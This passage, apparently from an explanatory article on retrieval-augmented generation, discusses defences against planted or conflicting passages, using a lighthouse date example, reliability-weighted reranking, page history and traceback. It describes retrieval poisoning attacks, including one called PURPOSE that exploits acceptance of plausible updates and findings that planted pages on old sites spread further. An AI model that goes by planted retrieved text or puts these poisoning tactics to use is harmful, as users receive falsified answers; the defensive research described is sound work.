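Removing conflicting passages also carries a risk when there is no attacker. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) reused RAMDocs with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that asking a model directly which passages conflicted tended to discard too much useful evidence. Locating the conflict step by step preserved more of it.

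### What source history can add

An honest mistake and a planted falsehood can have identical wording. A heritage listing that dates the lighthouse to 1879 might contain an old copying error or an attacker's edit from last week, and analysing the sentence won't show which. The page's history might show this if it records who published the date, when it first appeared and what else the same account has changed.

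According to *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026), standard RAG designs treat retrieved passages as interchangeable, although a system called RA-RAG estimates how reliable each source is. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies a passage's relevance by a reliability score when ranking it. To use invented numbers, a planted page with a relevance of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.3 scores 0.27, while a harbour history with 0.7 and 0.8 scores 0.56, so the planted page ranks lower even though its text matches the question better. The paper reports tests of this method against injected documents, but only under narrow conditions.

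History would also let a system respond differently to the two kinds of disagreement. If the heritage listing has given 1879 for fifteen years, the reply should probably mention it as a rival date. If the date changed last week without a cited record, the system could answer 1887 and send the edit to a person for review.

Attackers can fake some of this history, which is why Xiang and colleagues don't count timestamps as reliable evidence. A website's age is weak evidence too. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, planted pages appeared in far more answers when they were on an old site. Records that the attacker can't rewrite, such as the operator's own copies of earlier versions of a page, would be more useful.

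A defence that distrusts new sources may also reject accurate corrections. A historian who finds the lighthouse's original logbook and corrects the date would look much like an attacker at first, because both offer a recent claim that contradicts established sources. PURPOSE exploits the opposite tendency, to accept a plausible update. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that systems should check whether an update is traceable and correctly dated, for instance by finding the original announcement.

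Operators can also use source records after an attack. The survey by Tran and colleagues describes traceback, which follows a harmful answer back to the document responsible. Traceback begins only once someone notices the harm, so a vague answer may never trigger it.
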